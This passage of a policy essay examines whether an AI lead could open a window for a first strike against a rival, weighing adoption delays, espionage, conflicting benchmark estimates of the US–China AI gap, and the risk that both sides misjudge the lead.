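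Suppose launching and testing the satellites takes 24 of the 36 months in the earlier illustration. If AI did everything else instantly, the leader would still need 24 months, the same time the rival needs to notice and respond. The leader would gain a window only if AI also sped up the physical work, which is why AI-run industry matters so much to plans like Pimpale's.

Improved data processing requires little of this physical work, but people still have to be persuaded to rely on it. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. If the leader's government needed a year of trials and planning before it would act, the 21-month window would shrink to nine months.

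Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, argues more broadly that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt such a technology widely has often mattered more than its ability to invent it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform a country's whole industry overnight. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could quickly improve intelligence processing, because a few agencies could adopt it while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

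A decisive lead also has to last. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Pimpale suspects that AI companies have similar abilities today largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI does not give the winner a decisive advantage, the losing countries may catch up in time, and the winner could not dominate all of them combined.

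### How large the lead is now

Published measures of the American lead in AI are similar in size but differ on whether it is growing. Epoch AI says that since 2023 every model at the frontier of its index has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an American government centre found this year that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, performed about as well as an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. The centre thinks the gap is widening, but independent measurements show it staying roughly constant.

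Stanford's AI Index, however, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). It also reports that the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has always been American.

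Part of the disagreement comes from what each index measures. According to Fortune, Stanford's comparison uses Arena scores, which rate models relative to one another based on which answers people prefer. Two models can give equally pleasing answers even if one is much better at difficult research. A percentage lead in Arena scores is also hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero.

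Countries without a strong AI industry may be closer to the frontier than Pimpale assumes. He predicts that in the 2030s Russia's armed forces will use open-source models several years behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Russia would still need enough chips to run them on a large scale, and companies might stop releasing their best models if governments began to treat them as weapons.

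The same figures show that the length of a lead in months depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at eight points, which would take about seven months to cover at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year. A government could use another method and describe the same gap as four months.

These measures leave out systems that companies or governments keep to themselves, and they are weak evidence of how well each country's armed forces use AI. On present evidence, the American lead in published models is much shorter than the two to five years Pimpale allows for turning an AI lead into a first-strike capability. The lead would have to grow, or the United States would have to field new systems much faster, before the network of satellites and interceptors he describes could catch China unprepared. A lead of several months might already matter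 for data processing.

### Why both sides may misjudge the lead

Radioactive dust revealed the first Soviet atomic bomb within weeks, but the first superintelligence would probably give no equivalent signal, according to the Modern War Institute essay. Outsiders might not be able to tell when AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Even its builders might only gradually recognise what they had made, especially if its intelligence did not resemble a human's. Governments have misjudged rivals' technology before. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957, and the low cost of DeepSeek's models surprised them more recently.

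Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Each side could therefore enter a war believing it would probably win. One side might also have suffered a secret cyber attack on its forces and not know that they no longer worked properly.

Horowitz's article describes "hype periods", when people believe that a technology works better than it does. During one, the leading power might launch a strike that fails, while a rival might attack or loosen control of its weapons to avoid a danger that does not exist. In a trust gap, when people trust the technology too little, the rival would leave its forces exposed for longer, even if the leading power also hesitated to strike.

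Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have direct evidence. Such doubt makes preventive war less likely but also delays precautions. They think a rival would be most willing to risk war if it could clearly see the leader's AI improving itself rapidly. More openness about AI progress could therefore shorten a window of vulnerability and still make war more likely, unless the leader also showed that it was not preparing to use its advantage.

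The leader also cannot easily tell how long its window will last, because that depends on when the rival notices. Suppose the rival needs 12 months to adapt, and the leader expects it to notice the improved data processing in month 12, but a spy reveals it in month 4. The rival would have adapted by month 16, while the leader would think the window was open until month 24. During those eight months, the leader could order a strike without knowing that the rival's forces had already adapted.

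The rival would have good reason to hide what it knew. John Walker's spying had begun to erode the American advantage in sonar by the mid-1970s, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1985.
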